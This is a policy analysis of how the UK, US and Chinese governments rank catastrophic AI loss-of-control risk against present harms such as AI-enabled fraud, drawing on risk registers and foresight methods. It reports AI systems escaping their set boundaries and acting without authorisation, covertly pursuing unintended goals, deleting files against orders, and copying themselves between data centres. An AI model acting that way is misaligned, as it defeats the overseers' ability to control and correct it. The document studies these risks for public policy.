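# How governments rank catastrophic AI risks against present harms, and whether structured foresight changes the ranking

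## What governments are comparing, and how a risk ranking works

Risk ranking is how governments decide which dangers get money, staff and laws first. Many governments keep a risk register, a list of the serious risks they plan for, which officials usually score by likelihood and impact. Artificial intelligence (AI) is hard to place on such a list because it adds two very different kinds of entry. Present harms, or near-term harms, are damage that AI already causes or could cause with no new capability, such as fraud, biased decisions and synthetic abuse images. Catastrophic AI scenarios are events that have not happened, and may never happen, in which AI causes mass death, national collapse or comparable loss.

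AI-enabled fraud is a good example of a present harm because police forces count fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 22,364 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center that mention AI, with losses of about $893 million. These make up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses. The FBI has yearly figures for online crime going back to 2001, but its AI count is newer, and its three-year comparison for older victims has no AI figures for 2023 or 2024.

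The count is also imprecise. Investment scams with a reported link to AI cost victims $632 million, while all investment scams cost $8.6 billion. The FBI takes the gap as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved, but it could also mean that most scammers did not use AI. If every investment scam used AI, the AI figure for that category would be nearly fourteen times as high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, likewise finds that AI-enabled scams and fraud are well documented but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

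The other risk being compared is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's effective oversight and nobody can readily regain control. There are no past loss-of-control disasters to count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, drawing on evidence published before December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. In mid-2026, several companies and the UK AI Security Institute reported incidents in which advanced models broke out of their set boundaries and acted against real systems without authorisation. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), puts those incidents at Level 2 of its loss-of-control scale.

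Researchers have begun to count smaller precursors too. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched more than 183,000 transcripts of AI conversations that users had posted on X. They found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which a system covertly pursued goals its users or developers did not intend, or did something related. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing the subject rose 1.7-fold. None of the incidents was catastrophic. Eastern Eye (2026) later reported more than 1,600 "loss-of-control incidents" for 2026, using figures from an observatory run by the same London think tank. That is probably an undercount, since it depends on people noticing an incident and posting about it. These figures are useful, but they do not give a probability of disaster, because estimating how often such incidents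 lead to disaster would also require a record of disasters.

### "Catastrophic" has no agreed threshold

How likely a catastrophe is depends on what counts as one, and the literature has no agreed definition. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption to the global social and political order, as examples of catastrophic harm. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, classifies crises by the level of government response they require. An emergency calls for a local response, a disaster for a regional one, and a catastrophe for the highest level of state response, with effects that are at first unmanageable or mismanaged. An existential risk threatens to overwhelm every state and end in extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation.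 An event that killed 50,000 people and overwhelmed one government would be a catastrophe by CNAS's definition but fall far short of Chin's death toll. CNAS worries that policymakers overlook catastrophes of this size because public debate focuses on either bias and discrimination or human extinction.

"Loss of control" covers an even wider range of outcomes. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed the definitions in use in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* and found no consensus. The *International AI Safety Report* counts only cases with no clear path to regaining control, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". Read literally, that includes a coding agent that deletes files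 against orders, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues have already observed. Loss of control is therefore almost certain under one definition and possibly very unlikely under another.

Stix and colleagues propose grading loss-of-control events by severity and by persistence, or how hard the harm is to interrupt. A "deviation" causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain, and stays below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. A single risk-register entry with one score for all three would be close to meaningless.

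### Likelihood, impact and expected loss

Governments usually rank such entries with a likelihood-impact matrix, a grid with bands of probability along one side and bands of damage along the other. Each risk goes into one cell, and cells near the high-probability, high-damage corner rank first. Officials often score a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. British officials also separate acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which are continuous long-term challenges that erode security, the economy or ways of life. Fraud looks chronic and a sudden loss of control looks acute, so the two may not be placed on the same grid.

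The matrix is based on a simpler quantity, expected loss, which is probability multiplied by damage. In a hypothetical example, harm A is certain to kill 100 people a year, or 500 over five years, while event B has a 0.1% chance of killing one million people over the same five years. B's expected loss is 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000 deaths, twice A's. If B's probability is only 0.01%, its expected loss falls to 100 deaths, a fifth of A's, and A ranks higher. The two are equal when B's probability is 0.05%.

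On a typical matrix, though, 0.1% and 0.01% fall in the same lowest band, which commonly covers everything below some fraction of one percent, as in the British scheme. Finding that B is ten times more likely than previously thought would reverse the ranking by expected loss but leave B in the same cell.

Excluding extreme scenarios can also change the ranking. Suppose officials decide that a million deaths is too far-fetched and instead score a milder version of B, with a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people. Its expected loss is 100 deaths, and the score leaves out the outcome that might have put B ahead of A.

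The example is also simpler than real cases because it measures both dangers in deaths. Fraud mostly costs people money, and a biased decision may deprive someone of a job or a home, so a ministry has to decide how much each kind of harm counts relative to the others, either explicitly or through the way it defines its impact bands.

### Arguments for each order

Researchers disagree about which AI risks should come first. Chin cites one work that models how superintelligent AI could cause a catastrophe and calls for making that risk a significant research priority. Chin also cites one that treats this danger as hypothetical and argues for putting resources first into more limited systems.

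People who would put the catastrophe first usually rely on expected loss. This is attractive because every death counts equally, whatever the cause, and a small chance of an enormous loss gets due weight. But expected loss ranks dangers, while a government has to choose between measures against them. Suppose £10 million would halve harm A, saving 250 lives over five years. If the same sum would cut the probability of event B by a tenth, it would save 100 lives in expectation, even on the higher estimate of 0.1%. The money should then go to A, although B is the larger risk. For loss of control, nobody has good figures for how much a given sum would reduce the risk, and this is arguably a bigger weakness in the argument than the missing probability.

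The case for putting present harms first often starts from the claim that people already suffering them have on the state. Suppose harm A gives each member of a group of 10,000 people a 1 in 20 chance of dying within five years, while event B gives each resident of a country of 60 million a 1 in 60,000 chance of dying over the same period. B has the higher expected death toll, 1,000 against 500, but someone who thinks policy should answer to the strongest individual complaint rather than the total will help the 10,000 first. That position is respectable, and it fits harms such as biased decisions, which fall on particular groups. It is weaker when a present harm is spread thinly over the population. It also gives no reason to discount B's victims as future people, because nearly all of those who would die within five years are alive today. At most, it supports guaranteeing a minimum of spending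 on people whom AI is already harming, and leaves open how to divide the rest of the budget.

A more technical objection to putting B first is that its probability is invented. Loss of control is a case of deep uncertainty, meaning that experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. ASIS, an association of security professionals, says in its summary of the 2026 safety report that some experts call loss of control implausible while others think it likely enough to worry about. A tenfold disagreement is enough to reverse the hypothetical ranking, and the gap between "implausible" and "likely enough" could easily be wider. Without frequency data, officials may judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic, which experiments have tested at length). They may also reason by analogy, judging AI by its likeness to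 a known case such as nuclear weapons.

The objection is sound as far as it goes, but the clean record so far is also very weak evidence of safety. If B had a constant 0.1% chance in each five-year period, it would take about 3,000 such periods without a disaster, some 15,000 years, to reject that figure with 95% confidence. A government that puts A first on grounds of expected deaths alone is acting as if the chance of B were below 0.05%, even if it never writes down a number. It is more honest to work out this break-even figure and ask whether anyone has good reason to think the chance is above or below it. Sometimes nobody will, and then expected loss does not settle the order.

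Some people see irreversibility as a reason to act on B anyway. After a wave of fraud, a government can compensate victims and change the rules, but after a collapse there may be no government left to do either. Officials can account for this by giving each death in B more weight. If they count each one as five, because the event would also destroy the hospitals, courts and food supply that recovery depends on, the break-even probability falls from 0.05% to 0.01%. They still have to take the probability into account, since otherwise any permanent disaster that somebody can imagine would justify unlimited spending.

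The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI capabilities advance quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts too soon may entrench ineffective measures, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The possibility of irreversible harm seems to favour measures that are easy to undo, such as incident reporting and emergency plans, more clearly than it favours large and permanent commitments.

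Finally, some writers think the conflict between addressing present harms and preventing catastrophic risks is partly false. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field should include every effort to reduce harm from AI, from bias and loss of privacy to large-scale terrorism, and should judge each effort on its merits. The research they survey gives this view some support. Developers filter training data to remove both hateful material and dangerous technical information, and testers check models for both hate speech and instructions for making dangerous chemicals. One harm can also lead to another. CNAS points out that AI tools can degrade public information and so weaken a state's ability to cope with a crisis, and Chin gives the example of mass unemployment leading to political instability.

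In the worked example, a measure that cut A by 10% and the probability of B by 20% would save 50 lives for certain and 200 in expectation. Even on the lower estimate of B, it would save an expected 70 lives in total, so it might be worth funding whichever ranking is right. This applies only to measures that reduce both risks. A rule that makes banks refund fraud victims does nothing about loss of control, and someone refused a loan by a biased algorithm gets no help from an emergency plan for shutting down a runaway system. Officials and parliaments also have limited time. Measures that address both risks reduce the conflict between the two priorities, probably by a good deal in technical testing and much less in legislation.

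### Methods of structured foresight

Structured foresight means any explicit, repeatable procedure for thinking about the future. Governments use several, and the ones that matter most for ranking AI risks are horizon scanning, scenario planning and expert elicitation.

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of new threats and opportunities. A team chooses its sources, reviews them at regular intervals, discards irrelevant material and passes the rest to the people who keep the register. The transcript search by Shaffer Shane and colleagues worked in much the same way. They collected posts by keyword, screened them, scored each report out of nine and, after removing duplicates, kept those that scored at least five. Scanning can add a new danger to the register, but it does little to show how probable that danger is.

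In scenario planning, a group writes several plausible futures and tests policies against each. The group does not have to assign probabilities to the futures. It can look for a policy that does tolerably well in all of them, which makes the method attractive under deep uncertainty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes four such scenarios from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. They cover AI capabilities by 2030 and range from stagnation to accelerating progress. But vivid scenarios can inflate estimates of risk, because people tend to give an event a higher total probability when it is broken into detailed parts, which is known as the unpacking effect.

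Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining and combining experts' judgments, often as probabilities. In a Delphi study, experts answer in rounds, and between rounds they see the group's anonymous answers and may revise their own. Of the three methods, expert elicitation comes closest to supplying the number required in the matrix for event B. But experts can agree on a wrong figure, and there is no record to check it against when the disaster has never occurred.

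### Use, belief and action

A ministry can run any of these exercises and change nothing. If it commissions a Delphi study of event B, the published report proves only that it used the method. To show that the study changed beliefs, a researcher needs officials' estimates from before and after it, and preferably a comparison group that took no part. A change in what the government does would appear in a budget, a statute or a new office. The researcher would still have to show that the study caused the change, rather than an election or a focusing event (a sudden, visible event that moves an issue up the political agenda).

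Any one of these can occur without the others. Officials may become more worried about B but get no money from the treasury, or funding may shift after a scandal although nobody's estimate has changed. The matrix can also keep a changed estimate from affecting the ranking. If the Delphi study persuaded every official in the ministry to raise the chance of B from 0.01% to 0.1%, B could still be in the same cell in next year's register.

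## Official documents: the United Kingdom's risk registers

The British government ranks possible emergencies in a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. Since 2008 it has also published a version of this document, the National Risk Register. None of the last three editions (August 2023, January 2025 and July 2026) gives AI its own score, because of a decision officials made in 2022 about risk categories.

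### AI in three editions

The 2020 register listed chronic risks as well as emergencies. Officials dropped chronic risks from the classified assessment in 2022, so the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) scores 89 acute risks and only describes chronic ones, in a few pages. Those pages cover AI, along with climate change, antimicrobial resistance and organised crime. The two examples of harm from AI are increased misinformation and, if the country handles AI badly, a loss of economic competitiveness. The passages on AI contain nothing about mass death or loss of control, but in them the government promises to host the first global summit on AI safety and to set up a central function for monitoring AI risks.

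The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), published on 16 January, was the first edition to use what officials call a dynamic process, in which they can update individual risks whenever the evidence changes. The government lists eleven changes since 2023, none of them about AI. For example, it now rates disruption to oil trade routes as more likely and African swine fever as more damaging.

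The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) followed on 14 July and covers 95 risks, counting eight linked scenarios. Defence Online (2026) reported that seven were new. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes them:

- interference in the democratic process
- digital resilience failure
- a cyber attack on data infrastructure
- other disruption to data infrastructure
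- a cyber attack on water infrastructure
- disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the gas transmission network

Loss of control over AI is not among the listed risks. AI appears as a factor that worsens other risks, mainly by automating cyber attacks and letting less skilled people launch them. The government withholds some sensitive risks from the public version, so the classified assessment may include loss of control.

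### How officials score a risk

Each risk has an owner, normally the department that deals with the subject day to day. The owner consults experts and writes a reasonable worst-case scenario. In the scenario for "disease X", a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, up to half the population develops symptoms.

The owner then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious acts, because the UK Government thinks malicious threats change faster. For an attack, analysts weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability, and turn the result into a percentage. The percentage falls into one of five bands, each about five times as high as the one below.

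Officials give impact a separate score from 1 to 5, based on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. In 2023 they scored each dimension from 0 to 5 and combined the results. The 2026 guide describes the scoring slightly differently, with the most severe consequences driving the score.

| Score | Likelihood (2026) | Deaths, if this is the impact score (2023) | Economic cost, if this is the impact score (2023) |
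|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Panels of specialists from government, industry, charities and universities then challenge the scores, and officials plot the risk on the matrix.

Because the two time periods differ, risks that are equally likely in any given year can receive different scores. An AI disaster with a constant 0.25% chance of happening each year would score 3 for likelihood as an accident, because it has a 1.2% chance over five years. As an attack, it would score 2, because it has a 0.5% chance over two years. A terrorist who used AI to design a pathogen would clearly come under the two-year rule. A system that escaped control without any person intending harm would presumably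 count as an accident. But the government defines malicious risks by the intentions of "malign actors", and it is not obvious how officials would treat an AI system that was itself pursuing a harmful goal.

The top level of the impact scale also covers a very wide range. On the 2023 indicators, "catastrophic" starts just above 1,000 deaths, whereas Chin's example of a catastrophe was several million. Event B from the earlier worked example, which would kill a million people, gets the same impact score as an event that would kill 1,001. If each has a 0.1% chance of happening, they fall in the same cell, although the expected loss is 1,000 deaths for Event B and about one for the other.

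The lowest likelihood band has no stated minimum. Some accounts of the register describe a floor of 1 in 100,000, below which officials ignore a risk, but neither the 2023 scoring rules nor the 2026 guide includes one. Such a floor would not have excluded event B anyway, since even the lower estimate of its likelihood, 0.01% or 1 in 10,000, is above it.

The government can fairly reply that it built the matrix for contingency planning. Hospitals and emergency services might prepare in much the same way for any event above a certain size, so a finer scale above that size would not help them. The defence is weaker when someone uses the register to decide how much to spend on prevention, because the difference between a thousand deaths and a million then matters a great deal.

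### What classing AI as chronic does

The government says it separates chronic risks from acute ones because chronic risks call for changes in policy, while acute risks call for an emergency response. This reasoning suits biased decisions and job losses well enough, but it fits a sudden loss of control poorly, since that would meet the government's own definition of an acute risk. In 2023 the government acknowledged that advances in AI have implications for both types.

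The scheme does not force officials to choose one or the other. Climate change is a chronic risk with no cell in the matrix, but floods and heatwaves, which it makes worse, have their own cells. Officials could treat AI the same way, and to some extent they already do. At every update, the UK Government requires the owners of acute risks to show how chronic risks, including AI, appear in those acute risks and aggravate them. The department that owns the risk of cyber attacks therefore has to take AI into account.

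But this only works where the register already lists an acute risk. If AI doubles the chance of a given cyber attack from 3% to 6%, the likelihood score rises from 3 to 4, but if it doubles the chance from 6% to 12%, the score stays the same. No risk owner has to report a disaster that begins with the AI system itself unless somebody creates an entry for it. Such an entry need not have a precedent, since the register already includes a pandemic from a pathogen that nobody has identified and a nuclear miscalculation between other countries.

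The "chronic" label also keeps most present AI harms off the matrix. The register classes fraud and disinformation as chronic risks too, so it does not rank AI-enabled fraud against loss of control the way it ranks floods against blackouts.

Officials now revise acute risks on a rolling basis, but they describe their assessment of chronic risks, which includes AI, as a snapshot and plan to replace it only before the end of the current Parliament. AI is therefore in the document that the government updates less often, although it is changing faster than almost anything else on either list.

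### The AI entry in the Chronic Risks Analysis

That snapshot is the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which the UK Government published on 8 July 2025 as its first assessment designed for medium- and long-term risks. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science thought probability scores worked poorly for such risks, so they used structured foresight instead. They reviewed the literature and had experts challenge it. They then took possible futures from existing government scenarios, or held workshops where there were none, and mapped which risks make others worse.

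The resulting list of 26 risks is in no order of importance. The closest thing to a ranking is the number of connections each risk has. State threats have the most, and terrorism, cyber security and climate change tie for second. AI is not among these four. The number of connections is a poor guide to severity, because AI's link to biological weapons counts the same as its link to fraud.

Officials say the AI entry focuses on frontier AI, meaning highly capable models that can do a wide range of tasks. Most of its evidence would fit a much broader and older discussion of AI. The entry covers biased outputs, privacy, copyright, disinformation, fraud, child sexual abuse material, job losses, lower tax revenue and energy use. It mentions cyber attacks several times. Biological weapons appear in one line of a diagram, where an arrow connects AI to the acute risk of a chemical, biological, radiological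 or nuclear attack.

The entry does not mention loss of control. The closest phrase, in the definition, is about rapid advances "outpacing safety measures", which could refer to almost any AI harm. The long-term uncertainties it lists are how many jobs AI will displace and whether countries will enter an AI arms race.

The entry is weak evidence that officials rank present harms first, although they may do so. The published analysis is written for businesses, charities, academics and emergency planners as well as policymakers, and some of these readers, such as small firms, can act against fraud but can do very little about a runaway system. The government also mentions tailored versions for policymakers, which may have different contents. Half of the entry's 14 footnotes cite material from 2023, so its evidence was already ageing when it came out.

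The advice on running workshops shows more clearly how extreme scenarios can be left out. The advice is for organisations to combine several chronic risks, perhaps chosen at random so that participants rely less on their preconceptions, and to write short scenarios from them. In the worked example, criminals use AI to design better ransomware, and firms cannot hire enough skilled people to defend themselves. Participants then follow one scenario up to 20 years ahead.

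The UK Government warns against "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives" because the future will probably be mixed. If the discussion becomes too utopian, the organiser should ask about the downside, or about the upside if it becomes too dystopian. A few lines later, it recommends an exercise in which participants do not dismiss anything as too improbable.

Participants could follow both instructions by accepting every idea at first and then developing the chosen scenario in a balanced way. Balance is sensible for most chronic risks, since a society with fewer clerical jobs may well have some advantages, but it makes little sense for a catastrophe. Asking for the upside of a scenario in which AI kills millions of people will mostly shift the discussion to a milder scenario, and an organiser who follows the advice may never learn whether the group found the original plausible. Nobody has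 shown that this happened in the government's own workshops, although their methods came from the same Government Office for Science toolkit as the advice.

### The register that includes loss of control

A member of Parliament asked the Cabinet Office in February 2026 whether the next National Risk Register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. The minister, Dan Jarvis (2026), did not say whether it would. In *Artificial Intelligence*, his written answer of 25 February, he said that officials keep all risks under review and that AI was already a chronic risk. He added that a separate AI risk register, held by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, covers "the full spectrum of AI risks", including loss-of-control scenarios.

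A week later, Kanishka Narayan (2026), a minister in that department, answered a related question (*Artificial Intelligence*). He said the government was preparing for the possibility of "very rapid progress" in AI with transformative effects on society and national security. He added that the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, works on cyber misuse, chemical and biological risks, and autonomous AI capabilities.

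These answers show that at least one department had written scenarios for loss of control, which rules out the simplest explanation for the gap in the public documents, that nobody in government had thought of it. But the department has not published its register, so readers cannot tell how likely officials think those scenarios are, how they define loss of control, or what priority, if any, they give it relative to fraud.

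It also matters which department keeps the list, because the Cabinet Office uses its assessment to plan for emergencies across government, while the science ministry's register covers a single technology. The seven risks added in July 2026 did not include loss of control, so as far as the public can see, it remained a scenario in a departmental document. There may be a good reason, such as a separate entry in the classified assessment, but Jarvis did not give one.

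### New entries after recent events

Several changes in the 2026 register follow disasters that had been in the news. The UK Government makes the connection itself:

- The new risk of digital resilience failure draws on the global IT outage of July 2024.
- The entry on a national power outage takes in lessons from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.
- The new risk of a cyber attack on water infrastructure reflects reported attacks on the water sector.

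This could be learning or the availability heuristic. The timing fits both, because a real outage provides information about how outages happen and is also memorable.

The response to the Iberian blackout looks most like learning. A national power failure was already in the catastrophic row in 2023, and the government says that it "remains" a low-likelihood risk. Officials seem to have used the blackout to better understand how such a failure spreads, without treating it as evidence that Britain was about to have one. If availability bias had influenced the assessment, the likelihood rating would probably have gone up.

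The addition of digital resilience failure is harder to judge. The 2023 register had entries for technical failures in the financial sector, but officials added the broader category only after the 2024 outage. The outage may have exposed a real gap in the list, but officials could also have imagined beforehand that a faulty update might disable computers around the world. It would help to know whether anyone proposed the entry earlier and, if so, why the proposal failed.

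The most striking revision is to water infrastructure failure, which had the lowest impact score, "minor", in the 2023 matrix. By 2026 it had the highest and shared a cell with a pandemic. On the deaths scale, the lowest score means at most eight deaths and the highest means more than 1,000, although effects on essential services drove this change. The government attributes the change to further analysis, not to an event. But even when the analysis is sound, availability (how easily a risk comes to mind) can affect which risks officials choose to reanalyse, and reports of attacks on water systems may have led them to reanalyse this one sooner. Rolling updates make that easier than the old system, in which officials reassessed all the risks together.

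The revision is also a reason to doubt the scores. If careful officials could be four grades off when scoring a water risk, after generations of managing water, a first score for loss of control would deserve very little confidence.

One way to separate learning from availability is to ask how large a change the event justifies. Suppose officials have 50 years of records that show one failure of some type. The chance of another in the next five years is then about 10%. If a second failure happens in that time, they have two cases in 55 years, and the five-year chance rises to about 17%. The risk should stay in the same band, so a jump to the top band would suggest that the vividness of the event partly influenced the rating.

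If the original rate of one in 50 years was instead a guess that deserved no more weight than five years of records, a single failure would raise the five-year chance to about 42%, and a jump to the top band would be right. AI is much closer to this second case. A sharp revision after the first serious AI emergency could therefore be reasonable, and its size alone would not show that officials were biased.

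Comparing cases would give better evidence of whether officials learn from incidents or react to their visibility. Officials who were learning would respond as much to a little-known foreign failure as to a famous one with the same lessons, and they would not lower a score just because several years had passed without an incident. AI allows an unusually good test because the science ministry had loss-of-control scenarios by February 2026. If the Cabinet Office adds the risk after an incident from which the ministry learned nothing new, the incident's visibility is the more likely cause. This test would require the ministry's earlier assessments, which are not public.

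### Criticisms and replies

The UK government overhauled its risk assessment in 2022, drawing on a House of Lords inquiry that reported in 2021 and an external review by the Royal Academy of Engineering. The government's *About the National Risk Register* calls this the most substantial review since the assessment began. Non-malicious risks are now assessed over five years, so the two-year period that critics of the older register had in mind applies only to malicious risks. The government also added a measure of its ability to deliver services, which Covid-19 had shown was needed, and removed chronic risks.

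Five years is still a short horizon for AI. If officials thought a disaster almost impossible before 2031 but fairly likely in the following decade, the current rules would give it the lowest likelihood score. The Chronic Risks Analysis looks 20 years ahead but has no probabilities, so officials could not record that judgment in either published document. The government says it stops at five years because it can assess non-malicious risks with confidence over that period. This is reasonable for floods, which have long records. For AI, confidence is low even over two years, and a longer horizon would at least let readers see what officials assume.

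Another difficulty is that the register uses one scenario to represent a whole risk. This matters for loss of control because the grades of severity that Stix and colleagues proposed are so far apart. The register already splits some risks, with separate scenarios for coastal, river and surface-water flooding. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a Cabinet Office progress report published with the 2026 register, says that officials are reviewing the method to consider multiple scenarios and will start applying the lessons in 2027. The Cabinet Office thus accepts much of the criticism, but covering more scenarios would not improve the register's treatment of AI while AI has no entry as an acute risk.

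The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, objected to the 2023 register's reliance on likelihood. It wanted officials to also assess vulnerability to acute risks, based on how effective existing protections are, how good the crisis plans are and how fast the danger would develop. This approach is attractive for loss of control because officials can check whether a plan exists without knowing how likely the disaster is. But Britain has no tested plan for many imaginable disasters, and officials would still need something like a probability to decide which of them deserve one.

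The government does part of what the think tank wants, but separately from the register. Its National Capabilities Assessment is an internal review of how ready the state is for the reasonable worst-case scenarios in its planning assumptions. The 2026 assessment was the first with a dedicated red team, a group whose job is to challenge the findings, and the Government Office for Science supported it. The team held sessions on all 23 response capabilities. The Cabinet Office says the government is now dealing with the "systemic findings", but does not say what they were. The exercise may have changed officials' minds, but there is no public evidence yet that it changed a budget or a plan.

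Officials prepare for consequences that many risks have in common, so they can respond to a loss of power or a large number of casualties whatever the cause. Stockpiles and emergency teams would be useful after an AI disaster, which is the government's best answer to the complaint that the register omits particular threats. But those teams could not stop a system that was still copying itself between data centres. That would take technical staff, legal powers and contacts with companies, and planners are unlikely to assemble them for a scenario they have not been asked to plan for.

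## Official documents: risk assessments in other countries

### The United States: a law that asks for numbers

Britain keeps its loss-of-control scenarios in an unpublished departmental register. In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of December 2022, now part of the U.S. Code, requires a report on catastrophic risks. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) are in charge of the report and must work with officials from across the government, including the Treasury and NASA. The Secretary reports to four congressional committees.

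The Act covers events that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation worldwide, but it sets no minimum death toll. Its examples are pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and threats from "emerging technologies". It does not name AI. The first report was due within a year and later ones every ten years. Each report must give expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, compared with five years for the longest British horizon, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. Congress wanted the same two figures for each threat, but only "where reasonably feasible and credible".

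The department turned to a research centre that RAND, a policy research organisation, runs for it. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) studied the six dangers in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* and took AI and synthetic biology as the emerging technologies. RAND announced the study in its newsletter of 31 October, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), ten months after the deadline for the first report to Congress.

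The researchers searched databases by keyword and summarised the unclassified literature. For every danger, they asked what causes it, how it might unfold, how good the evidence is, whether the danger will change in the next decade and what could reduce it. They considered four kinds of consequence: deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and loss of human capability, such as people's health or control over their surroundings.

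RAND's scale for deaths has four bands, running from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more". It barely overlaps with Britain's scale, so Event B from the earlier worked example, which would kill a million people, gets the highest impact score in Britain but would fall in RAND's lowest band.

Willis and colleagues give no combined probability for the next 30 years, although the Act does not exempt them from providing one. They thought the evidence was too thin for several of the dangers, and they call AI "entirely novel". They considered structured elicitation of expert judgment but expected it to fall short for dangers this new or poorly understood. They also worried that comparing probabilities would hide differences between the underlying processes. For instance, geologists can date old eruptions, but there is no similar record for AI.

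The US government paid for an assessment that rejected expert elicitation in favor of storylines, which are step-by-step accounts of how a danger could develop and where somebody could intervene. This method is closer to scenario planning.

That choice leaves planners who must rank the dangers without a usable probability for AI, though they have one for supervolcanic eruptions. The researchers put the annual chance of such an eruption at about 0.0067%, or 0.2% over 30 years. They also quote a survey in which 80 participants gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, 25 times the 30-year eruption figure. They present such surveys as a record of opinion, which is fair.

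### What the RAND study found about AI

Willis and colleagues expect AI to do most of its damage by making existing risks worse, because AI, unlike an asteroid or a nuclear weapon, has no physical force of its own. For example, it could give someone who wants to cause a pandemic the information they need. An AI system that runs something important could also pursue a badly specified goal or fail on unfamiliar data, and its operators might not notice in time. The researchers think such failures could cause a catastrophe even without superintelligence.

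They discuss loss of control under the name "global human disempowerment". They think its likelihood over a century cannot be known, and they find "no compelling evidence" that it could happen in the next 30 years. They call existing accounts of it "thought exercises".

The support for the 30-year judgment is weak. The footnote cites an article on AI consciousness and a paper on whether new abilities in language models really appear suddenly. The paper has some bearing on how abruptly models improve, but the article has very little bearing on the judgment, since a system would not need to be conscious to escape control. Neither work estimates how likely people are to lose control of AI by the 2050s.

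A busy official could easily mistake a lack of compelling evidence for a low probability. Willis and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2024, two years before the loss-of-control incidents of mid-2026, so they could not have included that kind of evidence. The next report is not due under the Act until December 2033.

A summary table in the study marks the risk from AI as "increasing" over the next decade, but the accompanying text says the uncertainties are too large to determine any change with confidence. A briefing that used only the table would overstate the study's certainty.

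Their possible countermeasures for making an AI catastrophe less likely include safer development and even a pause until safety protocols exist. But AI is the only one of the six dangers for which they enter "not applicable" under response and recovery, reasoning that nobody knows what form the catastrophe would take. This seems too strict, since the Act requires a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophic incident, whatever the cause.

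Willis and colleagues recommend plans and strategies for risks backed by adequate evidence, and research to reduce uncertainty about the rest. AI would get mostly research under that rule. They also cite critics who think that talk of catastrophe draws money and attention away from present harms such as privacy violations and inequality. In response, they propose looking for measures that people with different ethical views could all support.

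### The American threat assessment

A second American document, the intelligence agencies' annual joint assessment of threats to the country, treats AI quite differently. *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), records the latest release on 18 March. The assessment is a narrative without a likelihood-impact matrix.

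Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes AI as a major subtheme of the US assessment and highlights its use in combat and its importance for economic competition. The National Interest (2026) praises the assessment's focus on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Intelligence services look for adversaries, so they tend to treat AI as something a rival might use or might be first to develop. An AI system that escapes its own developers does not fit well into this way of sorting threats, because that could happen without any foreign government intending it.

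The order of topics also reflects policy. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told senators that the assessment follows the priorities in the president's National Security Strategy, with the homeland first and global risks afterwards (Intelligence Community News, *ODNI releases 2026 threat assessment*, 2026). A danger's position in the document is therefore poor evidence of how likely the agencies think it is.

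Defense One notes that the 2026 assessment omits disinformation, a standard example of a present harm from AI. Disinformation has not obviously become rarer. Present harms, like catastrophic ones, can be left off an official list for reasons that have little to do with how large the danger is.

### China

China's government, unlike Britain's, lists AI alongside sudden emergencies. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents with earthquakes, cyber attacks and epidemics as potential emergencies that call for monitoring and prevention. In British terms, the plan treats AI as a source of acute risk.

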